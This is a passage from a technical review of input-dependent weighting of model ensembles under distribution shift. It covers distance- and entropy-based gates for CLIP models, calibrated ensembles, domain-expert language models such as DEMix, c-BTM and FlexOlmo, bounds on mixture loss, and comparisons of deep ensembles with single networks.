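Fixed weights can fail badly even when every base model is perfect on its own domain. They do so well here partly because a fixed average already responds to the input through the models' confidence. Suppose the general model gives "lemon" a probability of 0.9, while the fine-tuned model gives "tennis ball" 0.5 and "lemon" 0.2. With equal weights, "lemon" gets 0.55 and "tennis ball" at most 0.3. Wortsman and colleagues found that the general model has the larger margin between its top two scores on most of the shifted sets, while the fine-tuned model has the larger margin on ImageNet. They measured this for a model with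 only its last layer fine-tuned. A gate therefore has to improve on a baseline that already tends to favor the model better suited to the input.

There is still a trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) tried every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model. For output averages, the best α was 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the shifted sets. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points. For parameter averages, the best α was about 0.7 on ImageNet and about 0.4 on the shifted sets.

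### Distance to the general model's failures

Zhu and colleagues aim to remove this trade-off with a gate, which they call Variance Reduction Fine-tuning (VRF). It has three steps.

1. Run both models on the images used for fine-tuning, and keep the ones that the fine-tuned model gets right and the general model gets wrong. For each of these, store the fine-tuned network's features, scaled to length one. This is the failure set.
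2. For a new image x, compute the distance d(x) from its features to the k-th nearest stored point, with k equal to 0.1% of the failure set. Because all the features have length one, d lies between 0 and 2.
3. Give the fine-tuned model's output the weight
$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}$$
and the general model's output the rest.

The two models have equal weight at d = a, and b sets how gradually the weight changes around that point. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's weight is 0.73 at a distance of 0.9 and 0.30 at the maximum distance of 2. Distances in the ImageNet tests ran from about 0.40 to 1.63, giving the fine-tuned model weights from 0.86 down to 0.45, so the gate never came close to using only one model.

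Such modest changes in weight can still matter, because many of them happen around 0.5. When the two models are almost certain of different answers, the one with more than half the weight decides the outcome, so the gate effectively switches between them at d = 1.5.

The images closest to the failure set mostly show species that are hard to tell apart, such as newts and butterflies, which the general model often misidentifies. The most distant images include tattoos, cartoons and sketches, which look unlike the photographs used for fine-tuning.

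### How much the distance gate gains

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 with all layers fine-tuned. They chose α, a and b by accuracy on ImageNet validation images, without using the shifted sets. The rows marked "for comparison" come from their full list of α values.

| Predictor | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 81.3% | 53.7% |
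| Output average, α chosen on ImageNet | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Output average, α = 0.3 (for comparison) | 78.6% | 61.8% |
| Parameter average, α chosen on ImageNet | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Parameter average, α = 0.6 (for comparison) | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| Parameter average, α = 0.5 (for comparison) | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Distance-weighted outputs | 82.3% | 61.8% |

The gate matches the best shifted accuracy of any fixed α while keeping the best ImageNet accuracy, which no fixed output average on the list does. As expected, the gate helps more on images that look less like ImageNet's. Compared with the output average chosen on ImageNet, it adds 2.3 points on sketches and 2.0 on renditions, but only 0.1 on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble the originals.

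The gate's advantage over parameter averaging is much less secure. Lowering α from the chosen value to 0.6 reduces ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points and brings the parameter average level with the gate. The default of 0.5, which requires no tuning, scores 1.2 points higher than the gate on shifted data and 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. Even when Zhu and colleagues gave the gate an unfair advantage by tuning a and b on the labels of each shifted test set separately, its shifted accuracy rose only to 62.9%. The gate also runs both networks for every image, plus a search of about 1.8 milliseconds, while the parameter average runs only one network.

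Other tests gave gains of similar size. With a smaller CLIP model, the gate scored 52.0% on the shifted sets, against 50.0% for the output average and 50.5% for the parameter average. On Entity-30, which tests broad categories such as vehicles on subtypes missing from the training data, ViT-B/16 scored 72.7% with the gate and 71.9% with the parameter average. With a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gate scored 98.4% on the similar STL-10. The general model alone matched that score but was 8.5 points worse than the gate on CIFAR-10.

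### Known failures instead of training density

VRF measures something closer to local competence than to training density. Zhu and colleagues also tested distance to the whole fine-tuning set, which worked clearly worse than distance to the failure set. They grouped test images by distance and divided the fine-tuned model's accuracy by the general model's in each group. This ratio fell steadily as distance to the failure set increased, but with distance to all the training images, it hardly changed at distances below about 1.2 and rose before it fell. The general model classifies 68.3% of ImageNet correctly, so closeness to a training image is weak evidence about which model to trust.

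They also tried a hard switch, which uses the fine-tuned model if a standard detector classifies the image as familiar and the general model otherwise. The best of five detectors reached 58.4% on the shifted sets, no better than the general model alone, and 81.1% on ImageNet. Switching itself, rather than the detectors, probably caused some of that shortfall, because it discards the other model's prediction.

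The failure set is an incomplete measure of competence, though, because it leaves out the images that the general model gets right. Suppose one region contains 1,000 training images and the general model is wrong on 10% of them, while another region of the same size contains 100 and the model is wrong on all of them. Both regions have 100 stored failures, so a new image has about the same d in either, even though the model is far more accurate in the first. The share of failures among the nearest training images would distinguish the two regions.

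Another weakness is that the failure set comes from the images the fine-tuned model was trained on, so it includes images that model would have missed if it hadn't trained on them. If the fine-tuned model gets nearly all its training images right, the first condition excludes almost nothing, and the set contains nearly all the training images that the general model gets wrong. Choosing a and b on held-out images corrects the weights on average but doesn't remove the misleading points from the set. Building the set from held-out or out-of-fold predictions would remove them.

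Those held-out images are also all from ImageNet, so choosing a and b on them does little to ensure good accuracy on other data. Over 18 combinations of a and b, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 82.1% and 82.3%, while accuracy on shifted data ranged from 61.2% to 62.2%. Selecting by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have rejected some of the best settings for shifted data over a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

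### The variance argument

The method's name comes from a derivation by Zhu and colleagues that starts from the inverse-variance weights for independent errors. With two models, the fine-tuned model's weight is the general model's expected error divided by the sum of both models' expected errors. Zhu and colleagues then treat this weight as proportional to the ratio of the models' accuracies, which isn't true in general. For example, using error rates as a rough stand-in for expected errors, if the fine-tuned model is 90% accurate and the general one 80%, the fine-tuned model's weight is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If they are 45% and 40% accurate, the ratio of accuracies is the same, but the weight is 0.6/1.15, or 0.52. The derivation supports giving the better model more weight, but it doesn't lead to the sigmoid or to particular values of a and b.

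The independence assumption is also doubtful, because one model is a modified copy of the other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and work out the best weight for correlated errors. A positive correlation shifts that weight further toward the more accurate model.

To test whether the gate still works when this is taken into account, they grouped the images from ImageNet and the five shifted sets by distance and used the true labels to compute the best weight in each group, with the covariance included. The best weight still fell as distance increased. This is good evidence that the gate moves the weights in the right direction, at least on these datasets. It doesn't show that the gate moves them by the right amount, and the correction for correlation suggests that a steeper curve might be better.

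### Calibrating the models before averaging

An approach that takes less computation is to keep the weights equal and correct the models' confidence. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combines a standard model, which is better on familiar data, with a robust one, which is better on shifted data. The method uses temperature scaling to make each model's average confidence equal its accuracy on familiar data. If a model were right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, temperature scaling would shrink its scores until the average was 80%. The method then averages the two models' probabilities.

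Without this step, an overconfident model can dominate an equal average. After it, adding the two models' scores is provably the best combination on familiar data, if the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the true label. Each model then contributes separate evidence, so if one gives a class odds of 4 to 1 and the other 7 to 3, the combined odds are 28 to 3, or a probability of 0.90.

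| Mean over natural shifts | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

These averages cover 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new continent or photographs in place of sketches. The models' confidence doesn't have to be right on the shifted data for combining them to work. On one set of satellite measurements, the robust model was 5 points more accurate than the standard one in the new region but 6 points less confident, and the average of the two models still slightly beat both.

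The method fails when the correlation between a misleading feature and the label reverses. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds in training appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a standard model learns to rely on the background. On the groups of test pictures where this pattern is reversed, the standard model's votes make the calibrated average less accurate, so its accuracy falls between those of the two models instead of beating both.

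Kumar and colleagues also tested the usual alternative, choosing the weights by accuracy on familiar data. Over all 14 of their datasets, including three with reversed features, tuned weights scored 72.1% on shifted data, equal weights 73.1% and the calibrated average 74.7%. Tuned weights did especially badly for a CLIP ViT-B/16 pair on renditions, scoring 64.0% against 77.5% for equal weights. This matters for the VRF results because Zhu and colleagues chose the α of their fixed averages the same way. The method happened to give 0.5 for averaging outputs, but for averaging parameters it gave a value that was too high for shifted data, which made the gate's lead look larger.

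### Weighting by entropy

Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, also change the weights for every input, but they use no distance. Their gate computes the entropy H of each model's prediction, which is low when the model is confident, and sets

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{e^{-H_{\text{ft}}(x)}}{e^{-H_{\text{gen}}(x)} + e^{-H_{\text{ft}}(x)}}.$$

Entropies of 0.5 for the fine-tuned model and 1.5 for the general one give λ = 0.73. The method then uses this λ to average the two models' parameters, so in principle each image gets its own network. To save time, it sorts the images into a few groups with similar λ and builds one network per group. Evaluation still took 1,802 seconds, compared with 1,040 for WiSE-FT.

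On ViT-B/16, DaWin scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 66.9% on the shifted sets, against 83.5% and 64.2% for a fixed parameter average. These scores aren't directly comparable with VRF's because DaWin's fine-tuned model was stronger, so it is fairer to compare gains. When Oh and colleagues applied DaWin's weights to the outputs instead of the parameters, shifted accuracy was 64.9%, 1.3 points above the fixed output average. VRF gained 1.6 points over its own fixed output average, so weighting by entropy and weighting by distance seem to improve accuracy by about the same amount.

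By default, DaWin also uses the average entropy over the whole test set, which is unavailable when images arrive one at a time. Without this average, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on both measures. Skipping calibration had a larger effect, lowering ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 76.6% in the smaller ViT-B/32.

One of their control experiments, on ViT-B/32, raises the question of how much of the gain comes from matching weights to inputs. They drew each image's weight at random from a normal distribution centred on 0.5.

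| Weight on the fine-tuned model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8, chosen on ImageNet | 79.1% | 51.0% |
| Random, centred on 0.5 | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| From entropy | 78.7% | 54.4% |

Random weights, which contain no information about which model is better, produced 3.1 of the 3.4 points gained on shifted data, so nearly all of that gain came from a lower average weight on the fine-tuned model. The main benefit of using entropy was 1.2 points on ImageNet, where the lower average weight would otherwise have hurt performance. This helps when the kind of image isn't known in advance. Someone with labels from the target data could use a fixed α instead, since the best one for each shifted set gave a mean of 55.0%, slightly above DaWin.

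The same experiment shows that there is room for better gates. Weights computed from the true labels, which no real gate can use, reached 60.6% on the shifted sets.

### Later work

Fixed parameter averaging was still in wide use in 2025 and 2026, and had spread beyond image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages an early and a late version of a language model during fine-tuning, to combine the variety of the first with the accuracy of the second. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still plots accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data as a single α varies, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes WiSE-FT among the established methods. The continued use of fixed averaging doesn't show whether distance weighting improves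 on a well-chosen α.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists the same accuracies for WiSE-FT on ViT-B/16 as Zhu and colleagues do, including 82.5% on ImageNet. It also reports a test on ImageNet images deliberately altered to cause errors. The general model, the fine-tuned model and the model made by averaging their parameters all scored 0% on this test.

Choosing α remains a weak point in practice. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which adapts an image model to searching for clothes, tries ten values and picks the one that scores best on the same benchmarks it uses for evaluation. It argues, reasonably, that a single number can hardly overfit, but the chosen α still depends on data from the target. A labelled probe kept separate from the final test would provide the same information without biasing the result.

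## Combining language models trained on different text domains

A language model takes a text up to some point and returns a probability for every possible next token. With K such models, one can mix their probabilities anew at each token:

$$\bar f(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x_{<t})\, f_k(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, which is also the gate's input.

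The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

Text has a big advantage over house prices or photographs because every token is a label for the text before it. A gate can therefore measure how well each model has predicted the text so far, without manual labelling.

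### Weights from the probability of the text so far

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained a network with eight experts, one for each of eight kinds of text, such as medical papers, US court opinions and Reddit comments. In training, each text went only to its own domain's expert. For a new text the domain is unknown, so the gate estimates it with Bayes' rule:

$$w_k(x_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_k\, f_k(x_{<t})}{\sum_j \pi_j\, f_j(x_{<t})}.$$

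Here $f_k(x_{<t})$ is the probability that expert k gave to the whole text so far, and $\pi_k$ is a prior weight. This rule has the same form as the density-weighted rule for label prediction, with the prior in place of the z's. A language model's probability for a text estimates training density and also measures how well the model has predicted that text so far, so for text, density and local competence largely coincide.

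Small advantages compound quickly. If one of two experts gives every token a probability 5% higher than the other does, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.62 after 10 tokens and to 0.99 after 100.

Gururangan and colleagues tried three priors. The uniform prior assigns every expert the same probability. The updating prior is a moving average of the weights from earlier stretches of the test text. The cached prior is computed beforehand by running the network on about 100,000 tokens of the target domain. The table gives the average perplexity on eight new kinds of text, including tweets, program code and commercial contracts.

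| Predictor | Smallest network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Best single expert for each new domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Bayes weights, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Bayes weights, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Bayes weights, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

In the largest network, Bayes weights with the cached prior gave a perplexity 15% lower than equal weights did, whereas entropy-based token weights gave no improvement in Yunis's test. The lead over an ordinary network is large at the smallest size but only 0.1 at the largest. The cached prior also drew on 100,000 tokens that the ordinary network didn't have, and these are a labelled probe because text contains its own labels. With the uniform prior, the largest network did worse than the ordinary one.

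The eight DEMix experts are parts of one model. Each is a set of feedforward layers, which process each token on its own, but all eight share the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Training them therefore requires all the data in one place.

### Weights from distance to a cluster of training text

The next step was to train whole models separately and base the gate on distance. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called c-BTM, for Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge. It turns each document into a vector of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in many documents, and compresses the vector to 100 numbers. It then clusters the documents into groups of about equal size and trains a separate copy of a pretrained model on each group.

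For a new text, the gate computes the same kind of vector h from the text so far and compares it with the centre $c_k$ of each cluster:

$$w_k(x_{<t}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2}{T}\right).$$

The temperature T sets how sharply the weights respond to distance. If the squared distances to two centres are 0.5 and 0.7, the nearer expert gets a weight of 0.55 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.1 and practically 1 at T = 0.01.

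The formula is density weighting with a normal distribution around each cluster's centre, all with the same variance, T/2, in every direction. A cluster therefore can't get the most weight far from all the centres just because its data is more scattered. But the formula can still give one model nearly all the weight for a text unlike any of the clusters.

Gururangan and colleagues started from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 84 billion tokens of web text in total. A single model with the same training had a perplexity of 13.82 on held-out documents. The table shows c-BTM's perplexity with every expert active, except in the last row.

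| Temperature | 2 experts | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.60 | 13.49 | 13.45 |
| 0.1 | 13.50 | 13.24 | 13.01 |
| 0.2 | 13.54 | 13.50 | 13.28 |
| 1 | 13.69 | 14.19 | 15.04 |
| Nearest expert only | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.55 |

At T = 1 the weights are too even, and adding experts worsens the results because most of them are barely relevant to any given text. At T = 0.1 the mixture beats both the single model and the nearest expert alone. The gate needs only word counts, so it can choose experts before any of them run. Running only the nearest 4 of the 32 experts gave 13.05.

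When Gururangan and colleagues assigned documents to clusters at random, the ensemble did worse than the single model, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. The test documents came from the same web corpus as the training data, however, so these perplexities don't measure how well the ensemble handles new kinds of text.

A separate experiment compared weighting experts by distance with weighting them by their accuracy on worked examples. On six classification tasks, each with eight worked examples in the prompt, the nearest of 16 experts averaged 65.4% accuracy, while the expert most accurate on the worked examples averaged 68.1%. With all 16 experts active, the two methods performed about equally, at 69.9% and 69.6%.

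### Experts trained on data that nobody can pool

In c-BTM, one group holds all the text and splits it up. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite situation, in which several owners have data they can't share. It simulates this with a public model of 7 billion parameters and seven "closed" datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit.

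Each owner receives the public model, adds a second copy of its feedforward layers, and trains that copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of their own data while the public model stays frozen. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts also work together when combined later, even though they were trained separately. An owner can withdraw by removing their expert, without any retraining.

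The router has one vector $r_k$ per expert. In each layer, it scores expert k for a token by $r_k \cdot x + b_k$, where x is the network's internal vector for that token. The four experts with the highest scores process the token. Each data owner initializes $r_k$ to the average embedding of a sample of their documents, then fine-tunes it together with the expert. The bias $b_k$ is negative for every closed-data expert because, during that expert's training, the router chose only between it and the public model. Without the negative bias, the router may send it tokens that should go to another expert.

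A score like this would rank the experts exactly by distance if its bias were $-\lVert r_k\rVert^2/2$, because the squared distance $\lVert x - r_k\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,r_k\cdot x + \lVert r_k\rVert^2$ and the first term is the same for every expert. But nothing constrains FlexOlmo's router to rank them this way. The document embeddings come from a different model than the vectors $x$, and fine-tuning then changes the embeddings.

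Starting the experts' vectors from the public model's internal vectors would give something closer to a true distance, but it worked worse, scoring 8.7 instead of 18.2 on coding tasks. Shi and colleagues also found that vectors with random starting values ended up very similar to each other. The embeddings may therefore help mainly by keeping the experts' vectors distinct.

The table shows average benchmark scores. The likelihood-weighted mixture combines separately trained models, using the test prompt to compute Bayes weights like those in DEMix.

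| System | Public data and 3 closed sets | Public data and 7 closed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best closed-data expert alone | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Likelihood-weighted mixture | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on similar public text | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| One network on all the data, same compute | 46.3 | not tested |
| One network on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 | not tested |

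FlexOlmo beat the likelihood-weighted mixture by almost five points on the larger set. Nearly half of that lead came from mathematics, where FlexOlmo scored 48.5 and the mixture scored 23.1. The mixture did better on coding, with 24.0 against FlexOlmo's 17.2.

The router's initial values had little effect on the result. With three closed datasets and no bias term, replacing the document embeddings with random vectors lowered the average score from 45.8 to 44.4. Omitting the training alongside the frozen public model lowered the score to 38.8. If the owners can pool their data and use twice the compute, one network trained on everything is still clearly better.

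Sharing an expert also reveals a little of the data it was trained on. Given the first 32 tokens of a document from the mathematics set, FlexOlmo reproduced nearly the whole continuation for 0.7% of documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them.

### The lower bound for fixed weights

In their 2026 work on modular learning, Cortes and colleagues ask what a gate over frozen experts can guarantee when the mixture of domains is unknown. They treat a whole text x as one item. Let $D_k$ be the distribution of texts in domain k, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $D_k$ to expert k, which is the expert's average log loss per text above the minimum possible, measured in nats (natural-log units).

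Suppose the domains share no texts, and each expert gives zero probability to the other domains' texts. With fixed weights, the mixture gives a text from domain k the probability $w_k f_k(x)$. Its excess loss there is $\varepsilon_k - \log w_k$. If δ is the largest excess loss over the domains, then

$$\varepsilon_k - \log w_k \le \delta \quad\text{for every } k,$$

$$w_k \ge e^{\varepsilon_k - \delta},$$

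$$1 = \sum_k w_k \ge e^{-\delta} \sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k}, \quad\text{so}\quad \delta \ge \log \sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k}.$$

For two perfect experts, the bound is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and equal weights attain it. If one expert is worse than the other, the worse one needs more weight to attain the bound. For example, experts with errors of 0 and 1 need weights of 0.27 and 0.73 respectively, which give a loss of 1.31 nats on both domains.

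How bad 0.69 nats is depends on whether the weights are fixed for whole texts or for single tokens. If both experts are perfect but never agree on a token, equal weights at every token lose 0.69 nats each time, which doubles the perplexity. Equal weights on whole texts lose 0.69 nats only once. The reason is that

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k f_k(x_{\le t})}{\sum_j w_j f_j(x_{<t})} = \sum_k \frac{w_k f_k(x_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j f_j(x_{<t})}\, f_k(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

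The left side is the next-token probability under a mixture of whole texts with fixed weights. The right side is a token-level mixture with Bayes weights, as in DEMix, with the fixed weights as the prior. If the first token reveals the domain, the mixture loses 0.69 nats on that token and nothing afterwards. The bound is therefore the loss from having to infer which domain a text belongs to, which comes to 0.005 nats per token over a text of 128 tokens.

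### What an input-dependent gate can improve

Cortes and colleagues then let the weights depend on the complete text, but require the mixture's probabilities over all texts to sum to one. They look for the gate with the smallest loss on the worst mixture of domains, and train it as a game. An adversary shifts weight towards the domains where the loss is highest, the gate adjusts to reduce that loss, and a penalty grows whenever the total probability moves away from one.

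They prove that for some gate, the excess loss on every mixture with proportions λ is at most

$$\log \sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k} \;-\; H \;-\; J_\lambda.$$

The overlap term H is large when several experts could have produced the same text, and zero when the domains are disjoint. The diversity term $J_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathrm{KL}(D_k \,\|\, D_\lambda)$ is the average divergence from each domain to the mixture $D_\lambda$. For an equal mixture of K disjoint domains, $J_\lambda$ is log K. In that case, if every expert has the same error ε, the bound falls to ε, and Cortes and colleagues conclude that the gate's worst-case loss is no higher than the worst expert's.

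That conclusion doesn't follow. If the target is a single domain, the mixture is that domain and $J_\lambda$ is zero. With disjoint domains, H is also zero, so the bound is $\log \sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k}$, which equals the lower bound for fixed weights. A single domain is always among the worst cases because the loss is convex in the proportions, as the paper notes.

For two perfect experts on disjoint domains, equal fixed weights already achieve the new bound on every mixture of the domains. The bound is 0 nats on an equal mixture, 0.37 on a 90/10 mixture and 0.69 on one domain. Fixed weights achieve it because the proof bounds the gate's loss by the loss of a fixed-weight mixture.

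A better proof couldn't remove the problem either, because any model of whole texts must divide a total probability of 1 among them. If it assigns a total of $m_k$ to the texts of domain k, its excess loss there is at least $-\log m_k$. With K disjoint domains, some $m_k$ is at most 1/K, so the excess loss is at least log K in some domain, whatever gate is used. An input-dependent gate can correct some of the experts' own errors, but it can lower the worst-case excess loss by at most $\log \sum_k e^{\varepsilon_k} - \log K$, which is never more than the largest $\varepsilon_k$.

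The identity behind this kind of floor holds for any model whose probabilities over texts sum to one. Cortes and colleagues require this of their gated model too, yet they describe such a floor as a weakness of single models trained on all the data and say that a gate avoids it.

A label predictor does not face this limit because its probabilities have to sum to one separately for each input. It can give the right label a probability of 1 for every flat and every farmhouse. A model of whole texts also has to predict which domain will come up. If a prompt reveals the domain and the model only has to predict the continuation, the limit no longer applies to it either.

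### The experiments on Wikipedia, code and web text

Cortes and colleagues trained three experts, one each on Wikipedia, program code and educational web pages, with 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens per domain. They compared the gated experts with a single model of the same total size trained on all three datasets. A second comparison used experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each and a single model of 4.9 billion. The table shows the log loss per token on an equal mixture of the domains.

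| Model | About 20 million parameters | About 4.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model on all the data | 5.133 | 4.829 |
| Mixture-of-experts network on all the data | 5.080 | not tested |
| Frozen experts with a gate | 4.994 | 4.734 |

The gated experts had lower loss at both sizes, by 0.14 and 0.10 nats, and on six unequal mixtures of the three domains, by 0.10 to 0.18 nats. Comparisons between those mixtures are unreliable. The average loss on a mixture should be the weighted average of the losses on its parts, so the results for proportions of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) should average to the result for equal proportions. They average to 5.13 instead of 4.99, so the test texts or the models must have differed.

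The table doesn't include a fixed-weight mixture, but we can bound how much worse one could be. A gate's weights never exceed 1, so the gated probability of a text is at most the sum of the three experts' probabilities, which is three times their equal-weight average. The loss from weighting whole texts equally is therefore at most log 3, or 1.1 nats, higher per text than with any gate. Over 128 tokens that is 0.009 per token, so at the smaller size equal weights would have scored 5.003 or better, still much better than the single model. Nearly all of the gain must come from training the experts separately rather than from the trained gate.

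The smaller models were trained on only about 31 million tokens in total, and their losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 150 to 170. Larger training sets might well change the comparison.

In an artificial test, texts in one domain count upwards and texts in the other count downwards. The gated experts beat single models trained on the exact test proportions when those proportions were close to equal. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to contradictory rules that one set of weights can't learn. But any two neighbouring tokens reveal the direction, so a capable single model would be unsure of it only once per text. The result may have more to do with the tiny one-layer networks they used.

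A gate that needs the whole text can't be used to generate text one token at a time. One remedy is to draw complete texts from the experts and reject some of them, which takes about K attempts per accepted text. The other is to train a small router that uses only the text so far. Its ideal weight for each expert is the probability, given the text so far, that the expert is responsible for the whole text. In the counting test, such a router lost almost nothing.

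### Routers trained inside one network

Mixture-of-experts layers in a single large network resemble combinations of domain-specific models, but their router and experts are trained together on the same pooled data. The router takes each token's internal vector as input and can choose different experts in every layer. An extra loss term usually spreads tokens evenly across the experts so that the router doesn't rely on only a few.

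An expert's training domain is whatever tokens the router sent it. The router's weights may come to follow topics, but nothing in the training makes them reflect how far a text is from an expert's data. In c-BTM, by contrast, the clusters are fixed before any expert trains, so the distance from a text to a cluster centre still indicates how far the text is from that expert's data after training.

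Gururangan and colleagues compared c-BTM with a mixture-of-experts network that they built from the same pretrained model. The network did better than c-BTM with small training budgets, but with large ones it did worse than even the ordinary single model, and its training eventually broke down. They suspect that converting a pretrained model this way is unstable, so the comparison isn't a fair test of mixture-of-experts networks in general.

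## When input-dependent weights beat a single model or a fixed average

A gate can beat a single model even if its input-dependent weights contribute nothing. On the Tokyo land prices, Wakayama and Sugasawa's varying weights had an error 3.1 points lower than the best single model's. Equal weights account for 1.3 of those points, and learning one fixed set of weights accounts for another 1.1. Only the remaining 0.7, which comes from letting the weights change with place and time, is evidence for a gate.

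Equal-weight averaging needs no labels, fixed weights need enough labels to estimate a few numbers, and a learned gate needs enough to learn where each model is accurate. A study that compares a gate only with a single model therefore can't show whether the extra labels were worth collecting.

### Averages against single models

Most research on averaging under distribution shift concerns deep ensembles, which average, with equal weights, the predictions of several copies of one network trained on the same data from different random starting values. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. The ensembles had the highest accuracy of all the methods under shift, and at the higher strengths their confidence also matched their accuracy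 best. Temperature scaling matched confidence to accuracy well on undistorted test pictures but much less well as the distortion grew.

Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better, but five gave most of the gain. This is expected at least for squared error, where the gain from averaging equals the spread among members (Krogh and Vedelsby's identity). If the members differ only in their random start, the expected spread with M members is 1 − 1/M times its large-ensemble limit, so five members give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%.

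An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many parameters as one member, so a larger single network is a fairer comparison. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement at medium or high distortion. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues nevertheless argue that a good enough single network gains as much as an ensemble (*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, 2022). They plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. The single networks lay close to a straight line, and ensembles of four lay on practically the same line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks scoring 90% on familiar images score 70% on shifted ones, and networks scoring 92% score 73%. An ensemble that scores 92% on familiar images would then also score about 73% on shifted ones.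 Ensembles that combined different architectures didn't rise above the line either.

In one matched pair, a single larger network had the same Brier scores (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) as an ensemble of four small networks, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. The two also improved on largely the same images. This is compatible with the result for doubled networks, because Abe and colleagues compare models that do equally well on familiar data, and doubling the filters doesn't guarantee that. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train.

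Averaging can also reduce accuracy. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many parameter settings, sampled according to their probability given the training data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes one that beat an ordinarily trained network by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10, but scored 44% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, where the single network scored 69%.

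Their explanation concerns parameters that the training data leaves undetermined. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black (zero), so the parameters that multiply them have no effect on any training prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters pushes these parameters towards zero, whereas the Bayesian method draws them at random from the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels rise to 0.5 in a noisy test image, and the random parameters have a standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a first-layer unit then shifts randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. In a linear model, these shifts would cancel over many draws. But a ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero, so if its input would otherwise be zero, its average output becomes 0.2.

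This affects deep ensembles much less, because ordinary training shrinks the undetermined parameters in every member. On MNIST digits with artificial fog or changed brightness, an ensemble of ten small networks stayed above 90% accuracy, while a Bayesian neural network with one commonly used prior did no better than guessing.

### What recent studies of averaging report

Results from 2025 and 2026 still mostly favour ensembles over their own members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison with a ResNet-18, whose accuracy falls from 94.1% on ordinary pictures to 55.8% at the strongest distortions. The deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration on both ordinary and distorted pictures.

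Natural shifts are more informative than artificial distortions. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label the sleep stages of ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on mice with narcolepsy, on recordings from other laboratories and on rats. The scores below are macro F1 over the three stages. The rows with averaged parameters are single networks whose parameters the team averaged over a further period of training.

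| Predictor | Familiar mice | Mean of five shifted groups |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, one network | 89.7 | 76.0 |
| U-Sleep, averaged parameters | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| U-Sleep, ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 |
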